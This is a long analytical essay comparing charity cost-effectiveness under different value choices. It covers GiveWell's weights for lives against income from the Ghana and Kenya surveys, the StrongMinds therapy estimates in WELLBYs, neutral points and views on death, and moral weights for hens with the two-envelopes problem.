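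### The survey in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell paid IDinsight, a research organisation that works mostly in Africa and Asia, to run the 2019 survey. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods to Benefit–Cost* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. The team interviewed 1,820 adults from poor households in four regions. The respondents lived on less than a dollar a day on average, and fewer than half could read and write.

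The first method was to ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. Interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 people in 1,000 over ten years and a medicine or vaccine that would cut this to 15. Respondents could pay in instalments over the ten years, so that a shortage of cash would not limit their answers. On average they offered about $204 to protect a child under five. Dividing by the reduction in risk, 5 in 1,000, gives about $40,800 for one statistical life. Doubling a poor person's consumption for a year costs about $286, so a young child's life is worth about 143 years of doubled consumption. The figure for older people was 118.

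In the second method, interviewers asked people to choose between two programmes for their community. For example, one might save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while the other saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. The interviewers varied the number of families to find the number at which people switched. This method gave values of 318 for a young child and 167 for an older person.

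The table applies each set of weights to GiveWell's estimate for nets in Uganda and leaves everything else in the model unchanged.

| Source of the weights | Child under five | Older person | Nets in Uganda, times cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, early 2019 | 48 | 85 | 10 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 | 15 |
| GiveWell, current | 116 | 73 | 15.5 |
| Survey, payment for lower risk | 143 | 118 | 18 |
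| Survey, choice of programmes | 318 | 167 | 33 |

Nets score at least 10 times as high as cash in every row. GiveWell also found in 2019 that other plausible weights would not greatly change how it planned to divide money among its charities. The weights matter more for income programmes that fall just short of GiveWell's threshold for a grant.

Neither survey method gives a precise number. Only about a third of respondents could say at first whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk, though nearly all could after one or two explanations. The calculation also assumes that people will pay twice as much for twice the protection, but respondents who first heard about a reduction of 10 in 1,000 offered only about 50% more than those who first heard about 5 in 1,000. In an earlier pilot, a thirtyfold increase in protection only doubled the offers, so the implied value of a life fell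 by a factor of about 15. The survey used 5 in 1,000 mainly to match earlier research, and another choice could have produced a very different weight.

When asked to choose between programmes, Kenyan respondents gave answers implying that a young child's life is worth about 51 years of doubled consumption, while Ghanaian respondents' answers implied about 700. The Kenyan figure is below the example's break-even of 80 and the Ghanaian figure is far above it, but the margins of error are too large for either to settle the choice.

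### People who refuse the trade

The main reason for the gap was the number of people who would not trade lives for cash at all. Across both countries, 38% of respondents (52% in Ghana and 24% in Kenya) always chose to save one more child, even when the alternative was $1,000 for each of 10,000 families. Another 8% always chose the cash.

In January 2025, GiveWell made a grant of about $300,000 to test whether better questions would reduce these refusals. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* describes a plan for 100 respondents in each of two countries. The pilots took place in Kenya and the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Interviewers asked people to explain the questions back to them, gave them time to think, and tried rewards designed to encourage honest answers. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated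 methods* reports that none of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said they would choose saving one more child over any number of cash transfers.

Taken literally, such an answer means that lives and income have no common scale. A person who holds this view can still rank programmes by lives saved, using income only to break ties. But she violates the continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because no gamble between saving the child and gaining nothing is exactly as good to her as the cash. She would have to prefer even a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a child to any amount of money for any number of families. Hardly anyone acts that way. People in poor countries tend to pay little for preventive medicine, though GiveWell cautions that they may not know how well it works.

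Some people who refused probably did not mean it literally. In interviews, several doubted that the cash would reach families or that families would use it well. Others may not have wanted to seem callous. But many gave moral or religious reasons, like the woman in Migori, Kenya, who said that life "cannot be valued using cash".

The 2025 pilots also covered other kinds of benefit. Nearly all respondents refused to give up a young woman's access to family planning for any number of cash transfers. Belief in the sanctity of life is unlikely to explain this. People may see contraception as a right, or this type of question may lead them to refuse whatever the topic.

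Anyone who wants a single weight has to decide how to count the respondents who refused to trade. An average requires a number for each of them, which the statistical model behind the 318 had to estimate, while a median requires only the assumption that they value a life more than everyone else does. In the 2019 survey, about half of those who switched did so at $30,000 a life or less, which is about 105 years of doubled consumption. Together with the 8% who always chose cash, they make up only about 35% of respondents, so the median respondent valued a child's life above GiveWell's 100. But the median gives no number for Ghana, where the median respondent refused to trade.

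GiveWell called the refusals an extraordinary result without extraordinary evidence, and argued that if they were right, governments in poor countries should be behaving very differently. It also considered them no help in allocating money. The refusals do not help set a weight, but they do settle the example of 100 deaths against 8,000 incomes, because someone who refused would fund the health programme.

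### Whose values should count

The best argument for using recipients' values is that they know what the benefits are like. A family living on a dollar a day knows better than an analyst in California what doubling that income would change. Recipients may also count things that the model leaves out. Angelo Tomedi, a physician, asked GiveWell where it accounted for parents' grief, which he had seen last for many years. Chandler Brotak answered that GiveWell does not model grief separately, but that respondents can include it in their answers, and some in the 2019 survey mentioned it. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* adds the political argument that people in poverty should have a say in setting priorities, because whoever sets them holds power over people in poverty.

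However, survey answers mix this knowledge with moral opinion. Recipients have no obvious expertise on whether a child's death is worse than an adult's, but they have a strong claim to be heard because the deaths occur in their communities. GiveWell suggests that how far to defer to them depends partly on whether one thinks wellbeing consists in getting what one prefers, and partly on whether one accepts the moral reasons they give.

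Deferring to recipients also requires a lot of judgement by other people. The 2019 choices between age groups implied that saving someone over 40 had negative value. Redfern and colleagues did not take this literally because nobody they interviewed had argued for it. The answers also implied that seven- and eight-year-olds were worth far more than children of six or nine, so GiveWell used years of life lost as a proxy for the survey when it drew its curve. These decisions are sensible, but they mean that staff decide which answers to believe before recipients' values enter the model.

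Donors can argue that their values should count because the money is theirs, and GiveWell wants its weights to make sense to them. But the 70 donors it surveyed were mostly men and had limited knowledge of the lives in question. When GiveWell earlier asked a few donors for their weights, most preferred to defer to GiveWell, and donors who defer to its judgement cannot independently check it.

GiveWell's staff have thought the most about how to weigh lives against incomes, but its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, says in the GiveWell podcast episode *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty* that he doesn't think GiveWell has any particular advantage in finding the truth about such philosophical questions.

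Other institutions don't offer a neutral answer either. In 2017, GiveWell's best guess was that governments and health organisations implied weights of 93 for a young child and 75 for an older person, but most of the underlying research came from rich countries. While it was still called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving doubled the weight it put on health relative to income in poor countries. It now values a year of healthy life at two natural-log units of income, or about 2.9 doublings, which is about a quarter higher than GiveWell's 2.3. The two agree more closely on the deaths of young children, but only because Coefficient Giving chose to follow GiveWell.

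### Two weights in one organisation

In September 2025, GiveWell began using a separate weight for programmes that mainly raise incomes. For these, it assumes that saving a life is worth about 50 years of doubled consumption, half its usual figure (GiveWell, 2025). GiveWell researcher Julie Faller had said in a GiveWell podcast that people she respected often told her GiveWell might be undervaluing income. GiveWell planned to spend up to $10 million on such programmes in the first year, less than 3% of what it had directed in 2024. *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (GiveWell, 2026) describes a two-year test of whether to expand this work.

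At a weight of 50, the income programme in the example comes out ahead, by 8,000 units to 5,000. But GiveWell does not apply the lower weight to its health grants, so it can fund both kinds of programme without deciding which weight is right. Donors who share the lower weight would value an income grant that only just qualifies about as much as a typical health grant, while donors who share the standard weight would value it about half as much. GiveWell defends this as a way to serve donors with different values. It does not seem to have expected more surveys to settle the matter. Before the 2025 pilots, it estimated a 15% chance that a full survey would move its ratio of 116 to 1 by more than half.

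GiveWell also publishes a spreadsheet in which donors can enter their own ratio and see how its top charities score. This partly returns to the 2008 plan, with a number in place of a list of eight goals. A donor does not need an exact ratio to use it. In the example, she only has to know whether a child's life is worth more or less than 80 years of doubled consumption. If she thinks the answer is between 50 and 130 years, better evidence about the two programmes will help her choose between them only if it moves the break-even point outside that range.

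## Disagreement about the measure: health or happiness

A donor who uses GiveWell's spreadsheet can change the weight of a child's life relative to extra income, but the benefits in the spreadsheet are still deaths averted, disability averted and consumption gained. The Happier Lives Institute instead estimates how much each programme changes people's ratings of their own lives, and counts the result in WELLBYs (points gained on a 0 to 10 scale, multiplied by the years they last). UK Treasury guidance now uses WELLBYs, as the institute's *2025 Annual Review* (2026) notes, and the institute's *Understanding Our Impact So Far* (2025) cites the Treasury's value of £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices.

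Most of the argument about WELLBYs in charity has concerned StrongMinds, a depression charity that works mainly in Uganda and Zambia. It trains lay people to lead therapy groups, which meet for 90 minutes a week for six weeks and work on problems in members' relationships. The Happier Lives Institute's *Charity evaluations* compares this therapy with GiveDirectly's $1,000 cash transfers. A transfer does about five times as much good as a course of therapy, 9.2 WELLBYs against 1.8, but it costs a donor $1,221 with overheads, while the course costs about $45. Per $1,000, therapy produces 40 WELLBYs and cash about 7.6, so therapy is 5.3 times as cost-effective. The programmes reach different people, since StrongMinds treats only those with depression and GiveDirectly pays any household that is poor enough.

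### Six estimates of one programme

The Happier Lives Institute (2021) first estimated that StrongMinds was 12 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 24. That estimate covered only the person treated, and in 2022 the institute added benefits to the rest of the household. GiveWell published its own version of the calculation in March 2023 and got a far lower result.

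| Estimate | WELLBYs per treatment | Cost per treatment | WELLBYs per $1,000 | Times cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute, 2021 | | | | 12 |
| Institute, 2022 | 13.2 | $170 | 77 | 9 |
| Institute, early 2023 | 10.5 | $170 | 62 | 7.5 |
| GiveWell, March 2023 | 1.8 | $105 | 17 | 2.3 |
| Institute, late 2023 | 1.9 | $63 | 30 | 3.7 |
| Institute, November 2024 | 1.8 | $45 | 40 | 5.3 |

The Happier Lives Institute's *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) predicted that the institute's next estimate would be lower by about 25% or more. It was 52% lower. The estimate later rose from 30 to 40 because costs fell, while the estimated benefit of a treatment hardly changed.

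### What made up the gap

Both organisations started from the same immediate effect on depression, a fall of 0.8 standard deviations. The gap between 10.5 and 1.8 WELLBYs came from seven later steps. The table lists them by size, with the cost of treatment at the end.

| Item | Institute, early 2023 | GiveWell, 2023 | Change in the estimate | Institute, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each other household member, relative to the recipient's | 38% | 15% | −39% | 16% |
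| Life-satisfaction points per standard deviation of depression | 2.17 | 1.56 | −28% | discount of 8% to 12% |
| Weaker effect outside trials | no discount | 25% discount | −25% | no discount |
| People telling surveyors what they want to hear | no discount | 20% discount | −20% | no discount for trials |
| Multiplier for how long the benefit lasts | 2.1 | 1.7 | −19% | no discount |
| Publication bias | about 10%, relative to cash | a further 15% | −15% | 31% discount |
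| Household size | 5.9 | 5.3 | −5% | about 4.8 |
| Cost per treatment | $170 | $105 | +62% per dollar | $45 |

Multiplying the seven reductions together turns 10.5 into 1.8. Joel McGuire of the Happier Lives Institute divided the gap differently, attributing 34% to household benefits, 34% to the conversion from depression, and only 10% to the loss of effect outside trials. But his shares depend on the order of the reductions, because a reduction removes more WELLBYs if it is applied first. That is why a 28% reduction seemed to matter three times as much as a 25% one.

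Nearly all of these are questions of fact. Someone could in principle measure how much a woman's recovery helps her children, or whether she is still better after three years. Only the conversion from depression to life satisfaction also involves a value judgment.

### Items that evidence narrowed

The institute originally estimated that each other member of the household gained 53% as much as the person treated. With almost five other people in the home, this multiplied the total benefit by 3.6. The 53% estimate came from three small studies, in which the patients were mothers of children with psychiatric illness, carers of children with a severe neurological disease, and children who had been in road accidents. James Snowden noticed that the parents' depression had risen in the accident study, although the institute had counted it as falling. Correcting this lowered the estimate to 38%.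 GiveWell guessed 15%, partly because very sick children probably depend more on their carer's mental health than other children do.

In its reply, the institute rejected the cut in household benefits more firmly than most of GiveWell's other changes, and attributed the disagreement to differing intuitions. After larger trials, it moved its estimate almost all the way to GiveWell's. One trial, in Ghana, measured the mental health of both partners when one of them received therapy. Another, in a refugee camp, measured effects on patients' children. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The wellbeing cost effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (2024), the two trials together imply about 12%, while a separate analysis of each family relationship gave 21%. The staff split evenly between the two figures and settled on 16%, but rated the quality of the evidence "very low".

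The dispute over publication bias also narrowed. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find large effects, which makes a treatment look better than it is. GiveWell's 15% discount for this bias was a rough guess. The institute later tried several statistical corrections, most of which implied keeping between 38% and 99% of the measured effect. It used their average, 69%, and so now discounts the trials more heavily than GiveWell did.

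The conversion is harder to settle, because few therapy trials ask about life satisfaction. The institute assumed that a fall of one standard deviation in depression is worth a rise of one standard deviation in life satisfaction, about 2.17 points. GiveWell took off 10% because wellbeing had improved a little less than depression in five studies that measured both. It took off another 20% because life satisfaction probably varies less among people selected for depression than in the general population, so a standard deviation among them would be fewer points. McGuire weighted the five studies by their size, which cut the gap between the improvements in depression and wellbeing from 11% to 4%. He also checked four surveys and found that life satisfaction varied slightly more among depressed people.

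He accepted a related problem, however. Depression scores vary less among people chosen for being depressed, which makes any improvement look larger when researchers express it in standard deviations. The institute later estimated the size of this distortion from 408,500 survey responses and reduced the effects by 8% for the general trials and 12% for StrongMinds' own data.

If measures of depression and life satisfaction show different results, McGuire would give more weight to depression scores, which he thinks are closer to happiness. He understood GiveWell to care more about how satisfied people are with their lives. More trials could measure the difference between the two scores, but which score matters more is a question of value that trials can't answer.

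### Items that stayed open

GiveWell doubted that four to eight weeks of group therapy would help much beyond a year, and knew of no study that had followed such therapy in a poor country for longer than 15 months. An early critique, *StrongMinds should not be a top-rated charity (yet)*, complained that StrongMinds had promised regular follow-ups but published them only for its first two phases. McGuire replied that two long-term trials of other short therapies found more lasting benefits than his model predicted. In one, about 200 experts had forecast the effect after four and a half years, and the median forecast was almost a third too low. The institute's 2024 model assumes that benefits last about three and a half years, then raises the total by 54% to give some weight to studies with much longer follow-ups.

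The discount for weaker effects outside trials is also unresolved. Cohen, who wrote GiveWell's assessment, argued that a charity struggles to maintain quality as it grows, especially when it relies on trained group leaders. McGuire found the concern plausible but saw no evidence for a 25% discount in particular. In 2024 the institute still applied no discount for scale, though it did reduce its estimate because StrongMinds uses lay leaders, treats people in groups and offers fewer sessions than the average trial.

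Michael Plant, replying for the Happier Lives Institute, objected that GiveWell's discounts were each modest but together removed most of the benefit, with little data behind their size. He thought only 5% of the total reduction had clear support. He is right that the discounts risk compounding, but leaving one out also means guessing that the bias is zero. The institute has since come to rely more on judgement in its own method, averaging the weights that four of its researchers chose for each kind of evidence.

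StrongMinds reported that its cost per person fell from $74 in 2022 to $41 in 2023. The institute raised the 2023 figure to about $45 because some of StrongMinds' partners might have treated people anyway. At that cost, GiveWell's 1.8 WELLBYs per treatment would also come to about 40 per $1,000. But the cost fell partly because StrongMinds shifted to treating most clients through partners, and nobody knows whether the benefit per person has stayed the same.

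The two estimates of 1.8 also come from different calculations. GiveWell cut a large initial estimate of the recipient's benefit by about 70%. The institute collected many more trials, cut their average result by about 30%, and combined it with less favourable evidence.

### A disappointing trial

Some of that less favourable evidence came from the trial GiveWell had been waiting for. Sarah Baird, Berk Özler and colleagues tested a version of the StrongMinds programme among adolescent girls in Uganda and released the results in 2024. The institute calculates that the girls gained only 0.15 WELLBYs each. After adjusting for differences from the current programme and adding household benefits, it arrives at about 0.31 per treatment, below the 0.4 in GiveWell's pessimistic case. Judged on this trial alone, StrongMinds would produce about 7 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly fewer than cash.

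The institute gives the trial a weight of 20%:

- 84 trials of psychotherapy in poorer countries: 2.28 WELLBYs × 64%
- StrongMinds' own records of clients before and after treatment: 1.68 × 16%
- The Baird trial: 0.31 × 20%

These add up to 1.8. The trial would need a weight of more than 70% to halve the estimate, and more than 95% to bring it down to the level of cash.

The institute has good reasons for caution. The programme was a pilot in 2019, the first that StrongMinds had run with adolescents or with young group leaders, and the leaders had too little supervision. Of the girls offered therapy, 44% attended no sessions, whereas StrongMinds reports 4% among its current clients. The pandemic overlapped with the later surveys. But the trial was also StrongMinds' first use of a partner organisation, and that part is more relevant now than it was in 2019, because StrongMinds now treats 78%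 of its clients through partners. An outside check found that clients of its non-profit partners improved by 9.7 points on a 27-point depression scale, against 11.7 for other clients.

The institute says it would lower its estimate if a trial of similar size, testing a programme closer to the current one, found equally small effects. Such a trial is in preparation.

### Whether to trust the answers

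All these estimates depend on what people tell surveyors. At a 2026 workshop on WELLBYs held by The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, one funder said its main worry was that people report feeling better because they think the researchers want to hear it. If therapy clients and cash recipients exaggerate equally, therapy remains 5.3 times as good as cash. If only therapy clients exaggerate, and GiveWell's 20% discount is right, the multiple falls to about 4.2. The bias matters more in a comparison with malaria nets, because most of the value of nets comes from averting deaths, which doesn't depend on self-reports.

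The funder's other worry was how people use the scale. Adding up WELLBYs assumes that moving from 2 to 3 is worth as much as moving from 7 to 8, and that one person's 4 means the same as another's. The Unjournal's reading list for the workshop includes both a 2024 paper in which Plant argues that departures from these assumptions are too small to affect policy and work that directly challenges WELLBY comparisons. Experts have not settled whether the unit is sound, but they have narrowed the question to whether people use the scale differently enough to change a ranking.

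### Nets and the neutral point

GiveWell concluded that StrongMinds was about 25% as cost-effective as further funding for nets when it measured life satisfaction, and about 20% when it used its own moral weights and disability-adjusted life years. Switching from health to happiness therefore made little difference to GiveWell's ranking. Once benefits are measured in WELLBYs, the choice of how to value a life saved matters far more than the switch itself.

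The institute's formula for the wellbeing that a saved life adds is:

(average life satisfaction − neutral point) × years of life gained

The neutral point is the score at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The institute uses an average satisfaction of 4.95 and assumes that saving a life adds 50 years, from an average age at death of 20 to a lifespan of 70. With GiveWell's neutral point of 0.5, a saved life is worth 4.45 × 50 = 222.5 WELLBYs. Avoided grief and higher incomes add about 19. With a neutral point of 2, which McGuire personally prefers, it is worth 2.95 × 50 = 147.5 WELLBYs, plus the same 19.

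Therapy raises a living person's score, so its value does not depend on the neutral point. The institute used a cost of $3,000 per death averted, but GiveWell's recent grants for nets average $5,500. The results, in WELLBYs per $1,000, are:

| Neutral point | Nets at $3,000 per death | Nets at $5,500 per death | StrongMinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 | 44 | 40 |
| 2 | 56 | 30 | 40 |

If nets cost $5,500 per life saved, they are slightly better than therapy with a neutral point of 0.5 and clearly worse with a neutral point of 2. The two are equal at a neutral point of about 0.9, or about 2.9 if nets cost $3,000 per life saved. If therapy produces only the 17 WELLBYs per $1,000 that GiveWell estimated in 2023, nets are better at $3,000 unless the neutral point is above 4.

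Surveys do not yet show which of these cases holds. GiveWell's 0.5 draws on a question asked of about 70 people in Ghana and Kenya. A pilot by the institute with 79 people in Britain gave 1.3, and unpublished work by the economist Julian Jamison, with about 1,800 people in the United States, Brazil and China, gave 2.5. McGuire cautions against treating any of these as the true value.

The formula counts a life below the neutral point as worse than nothing, so saving someone who would stay below it counts as a harm. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve around 4.95 with a standard deviation of 2.37, the average spread that the institute found in low-income countries. About 15% of people would then fall below a neutral point of 2.5, and about 3% below a neutral point of 0.5. Few donors would accept that saving 15% of the people they help is a harm, which is some reason to prefer a lower neutral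 point or to doubt the formula. Better surveys can show where people place the neutral point, but whether a donor should act on their answers is a question of value.

### How bad death is

The formula also assumes that death is bad because it takes away the good life a person would have had. On this view, called deprivationism, the youngest people's deaths are the worst because they lose the most years. On the time-relative interest account, the loss also depends on how strong the person's psychological connection to their own future is. An infant has little sense of a future, so its death counts for less than an older child's. Snowden's figures for GiveWell, which made eight the worst age to die, followed similar reasoning. On the Epicurean view, death is not bad for the person who dies, so saving a life matters only for its effects on other people and on how well the survivors live.

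In its 2023 report, *Talking through depression*, the institute estimated that nets produce 56 WELLBYs per $1,000 under deprivationism and 29 under the time-relative interest account. On the Epicurean view, only the effects on grief and income count. The institute's 2022 figures for these come to about 6 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly less than cash transfers produce.

Plant complained that GiveWell had used assumptions among the most favourable to saving lives without saying how much its result depended on them. GiveWell replied that these assumptions most closely matched its existing moral weights, but Plant was right that the result depends heavily on this choice. In 2022 the institute found that, depending on the assumptions, the result could range from nets being 1.3 times as good as StrongMinds to StrongMinds being 12 times as good as nets. With its 2024 estimate for therapy and the same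 figures for nets, the range is from nets being about two and a half times as good to therapy being about six times as good.

Donors can spread their confidence across several views. McGuire would divide his roughly equally among the three, which gives nets about 29 WELLBYs per $1,000 if the neutral point is 2. The Happier Lives Institute takes no position on these views. In 2023 it named the Against Malaria Foundation as a second top charity beside StrongMinds, but its current list of nine evaluated charities does not include nets.

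### Nets that also improve lives

Even a donor with an Epicurean view might have reason to fund nets, if they improve enough lives. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) tested this by updating the institute's 2022 model of nets with assumptions from its newer evaluation of Taimaka, a charity that treats malnutrition. The estimated benefit of nets to quality of life rose sharply, to about the level of the institute's top charities. If that is right, nets match therapy before counting any value for the lives they save. Anyone who thinks death is bad for the person who dies, and an average life is above the neutral point, would then rank nets first.

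Giving What We Can decided not to rely on the institute's recommendations yet, partly because of this inconsistency. It called the decision "unusually difficult" and thought the institute's charities might still be better than GiveWell's for some donors. It was also concerned about how the institute weighs evidence. Friendship Bench, the institute's other recommended therapy charity, offers up to six sessions, but its clients attend 1.12 on average, and its own records show much smaller benefits than the trials.

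In its reply, the Happier Lives Institute agreed that its assumptions should be consistent and planned to revisit its model of nets, but it doubted that nets improve lives as much as the new figure suggests. The estimate depends partly on small gains in adult income, and researchers have far more direct data on the happiness of people who receive therapy than of people who avoided malaria as children. The institute said it was unclear whether a 1% rise in income for 40 years adds as much happiness as a 40% rise for one year. A reader guessed that the long, small rise would add more, but pointed out that most studies are too small to detect a 1% change in income.

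## Whose welfare counts: animals and future generations

The disputes over therapy and nets concern people alive today, and they seldom change an estimate by much more than a factor of ten. A donor who also counts hens can get an estimate hundreds of times higher than the one for nets, and counting everybody who might ever live can give one many trillions of times higher. These gaps come mostly from how much a hen's welfare counts compared with a person's and how long humanity will last if it survives this century, neither of which anyone can measure directly.

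### What a dollar does for hens

Campaigns for laying hens press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged birds. To estimate what a campaign achieves, a calculator multiplies the number of hens affected, the number of years by which the campaign speeds up the change, the chance that it succeeds, and the gain to a hen from a year outside a cage. Suppose a $200,000 campaign targets a company that buys the eggs of 400,000 hens. The campaign has a 50% chance of winning a promise, the company has an 80% chance of keeping it, and the change comes ten years sooner than it otherwise would. In expectation, the campaign spares hens 1.6 million years in cages, or 8 years per dollar.

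Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* gives a central estimate of about 41 years per dollar for the promises about laying hens and meat chickens that charities won worldwide from 2005 to 2018. Emily Oehlsen, who led grants for global health and wellbeing at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote in 2023 that the next dollar would do only about a fifth as much, because funders had already covered many of the strongest opportunities. That again comes to about 8 years per dollar.

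The gain to each hen is harder to estimate. In 2016, Open Philanthropy roughly assumed that leaving the cage makes a hen's life 25% better, so the 8,000 cage-free hen-years that $1,000 buys are worth 2,000 additional years of hen life. The same sum spent on nets buys about nine years of human life, if averting a death costs $5,500 and adds 50 years. The two are equal if a year of hen life counts for about 1/220 of a year of human life.

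| Weight of a hen's year against a person's | Hen campaigns compared with nets |
|---|---|
| 0.33 | 73 times as good |
| 0.1 | 22 times as good |
| 0.01 | 2.2 times as good |
| 0.0045 | Equal |
| 0.001 | About a fifth as good |

Oehlsen was answering a critic who had estimated that hen campaigns were 1,000 times as cost-effective as the best health charities. She put the gap at no more than a factor of ten, which she considered within the margin of error. She pointed out that the critic's figure implied that keeping a hen out of a cage for 0.85 years was worth as much as a year of human life. The critic had given a hen about a third of a person's weight, so a year outside the cage would have to be worth about 3.5 years of ordinary hen life. That makes sense only if severe pain is much worse than ordinary life is good, which Oehlsen listed as an open question. Replacing the 25% with 3.5 raises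 the value of a campaign 14 times and lowers the break-even weight to about 1/3,100. The two sides therefore disagreed about how bad a cage is as well as how much hens matter.

### Where the weight of a hen comes from

The weight of about a third comes from Rethink Priorities, which studied 11 farmed species between 2021 and 2022. It estimated each species' welfare range, which Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* defines as the difference between the best and worst experiences an animal can have. An animal that can feel only mild comfort and discomfort has a narrow range.

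According to *Moral weights for animals*, the project assumes utilitarianism (only total welfare matters), hedonism (welfare consists of pleasure and pain), valence symmetry (the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good), and unitarianism (equal amounts of welfare count equally in every species). Under these four assumptions, an animal's moral weight is its welfare range multiplied by its lifespan, so comparing a year of life in one species with a year in another requires only their welfare ranges.

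Since nobody can observe the welfare range directly, the researchers reviewed 90 traits that might indicate it. They then simulated predictions from many theories and pooled them, as Shiller (2024) describes in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*. One theory, for example, uses brain size to estimate how intensely an animal can suffer, and another uses how strongly the animal avoids harm. Faunalytics reports the results as about 52% of the human range for pigs and 33% for chickens. The estimates for chickens run from 0.002 at the 5th percentile to 0.87 at the 95th. Hen campaigns beat nets across nearly all of that span, because the break-even weight of 0.0045 is close to the bottom. In Rethink Priorities' *Welfare range estimates*, the researchers call the numbers placeholders, though the best available.

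Jeff Kaufman objected in *Weighing Animal Worth* that the numbers are hard to believe because they imply that one human is worth three chickens, 14 bees or 32 shrimp. He considered even 100 to 1,000 chicken-years per human year unusually favourable to animals. A defender of the project asked why 10,000 would be a more reasonable starting point. Neither side could cite a measurement, and Kaufman's range includes the break-even ratio of 220, so such intuitions do not settle whether to fund hen welfare or bed nets.

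Other objections target the assumptions. Many people think that love, knowledge and freedom matter apart from how they feel. Bob Fischer, who led the project, thinks that pleasure and pain still make up enough of welfare that a different theory would change the weights less than tenfold. Even a tenfold cut, to 0.033, would leave the hen's weight at seven times the break-even. Rejecting unitarianism can matter more, and studies of hens can't show whether doing so is wrong. A donor who counts a unit of human welfare a hundred times as much as an equal unit of a hen's, simply because it is human, gives the hen a weight of 0.0033 and narrowly prefers nets.

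### One doubt, two averages

Carl Shulman objected to how the project averages its theories. If moral weight depends on how much brain activity a pain affects, a pain in a large brain might matter vastly more than one in a small brain. But the project fixes a human's weight at 1, so on that theory a small animal scores close to zero, which hardly affects the animal's average across theories.

Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that a hen counts for 0.01 of a human or for 1. If a human's value is fixed at 1, a hen's expected value is (0.01 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.505. If a hen's value is fixed at 1 instead, a human is worth either 100 or 1, which averages 50.5, so a hen is worth about 0.02 of a human. The donor's beliefs are the same in both calculations, but the first weight is about 25 times the second.

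On the figures above, hen campaigns are 111 times as good as nets with the first weight and 4.4 times as good with the second, so the donor would choose hen campaigns either way. If the lower possibility is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, averaging in humans still makes a hen worth about 0.5 of a human, but averaging in hens makes it worth 0.0002 of a human, and nets become 23 times as good as hen campaigns. If the donor thinks that hens might not matter at all, the average value of a human, measured in hens, is infinite.

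The two-envelopes problem is named after a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and a player picks one without looking inside. The other envelope is equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much, so it seems that it holds 1.25 times as much on average and that she should swap. But after swapping, by the same argument, she should swap back. The error, as Shiller explains, is that "the amount in my envelope" refers to different sums in the two cases. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, she is as likely to gain $10 by swapping as to lose $10.

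Moral weights are harder to compare than sums of money, because they may have no common unit like dollars. In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik considered a choice between sparing one human or two elephants from pain. He supposed that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, and gave even odds to weighting individuals by their neurons and to counting them all equally. Measured in humans, the two elephants are worth either 0.5 or 2, which averages 1.25, so the donor should help the elephants. Measured in pairs of elephants, the human is worth either 2 or 0.5, which also averages 1.25, so the donor should help the human.

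Tomasik thinks that the right response depends on what the donor is unsure about. Suppose she cares only about activity in certain pleasure centres of the brain, and scientists have measured it in humans but not in elephants. The human's value is known to be 1, while the elephants' value could be 0.5 or 2. She can average the elephants' possible values to 1.25 and choose the elephants. The reverse calculation, which fixes the elephants' value at 1, is wrong because it treats the human's known value as uncertain.

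If she is instead unsure which moral theory to accept, nothing determines how one theory's units compare with the other's. Multiplying every number in the neuron-counting theory by 1,000 would change none of its recommendations, but it would raise the average to 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants, and the choice would switch to the human.

### What each solution costs

Tomasik would rather have the donor imagine a parliament than average moral theories. One faction gives hens a high weight, another gives them a low one, and they bargain over how to spend her money. This avoids an arbitrary choice of unit, but it gives her no single cost-effectiveness figure for hens, and the outcome depends on how she imagines the bargaining. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, also favoured dividing the money between worldviews. He found averaging in human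 units more intuitive, because there seems to be more value at stake in the world on the view that includes animals, but he had no principle for choosing that unit.

Another solution, the zero-one rule, sets the worst possible outcome at 0 and the best at 1 on every theory, then averages across the theories. In Tomasik's example it makes the donor indifferent between the human and the elephants. But the weights it gives depend on who else exists. For the donor who thinks a hen counts for either 0.01 or 1, if everyone's welfare is at stake, the rule gives a hen a weight of 0.34 when there are as many hens as people, 0.1 when there are ten hens per person, and 0.03 when there are a hundred, although the hens themselves are no different. Tomasik adds that someone unsure whether to care only about herself or about all animals would probably have to be selfish under this rule, because she can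 raise her own welfare much further towards its maximum than she can raise theirs.

Shiller, who works at Rethink Priorities, defends using human welfare as the unit. People know from their own experience how bad a pricked finger feels, and learning how pain relates to brain size would not change that feeling. He therefore fixes human welfare at 1 and non-existence at 0, and treats the theories about traits as competing guesses about what animals feel. On this account the project's uncertainty is factual, so averaging across the theories is legitimate, as it is when scientists have measured the pleasure centres of humans but not of elephants.

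titotal answered with a story about aliens. A human and an alien each know their own brain, and each guesses that the other has a 25% chance of a tenth as many neurons, a 50% chance of the same number, and a 25% chance of ten times as many. By Shiller's reasoning, each should value the other at about three times themselves, and each should rescue the other's friend before their own. titotal thinks that this must be wrong, because the situation is symmetrical. Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, described someone who has lost all memory of pain and pleasure. She would pay a penny to switch her help from an alien to a human, and then, once she felt something again, pay two pennies to switch back, whatever she felt.

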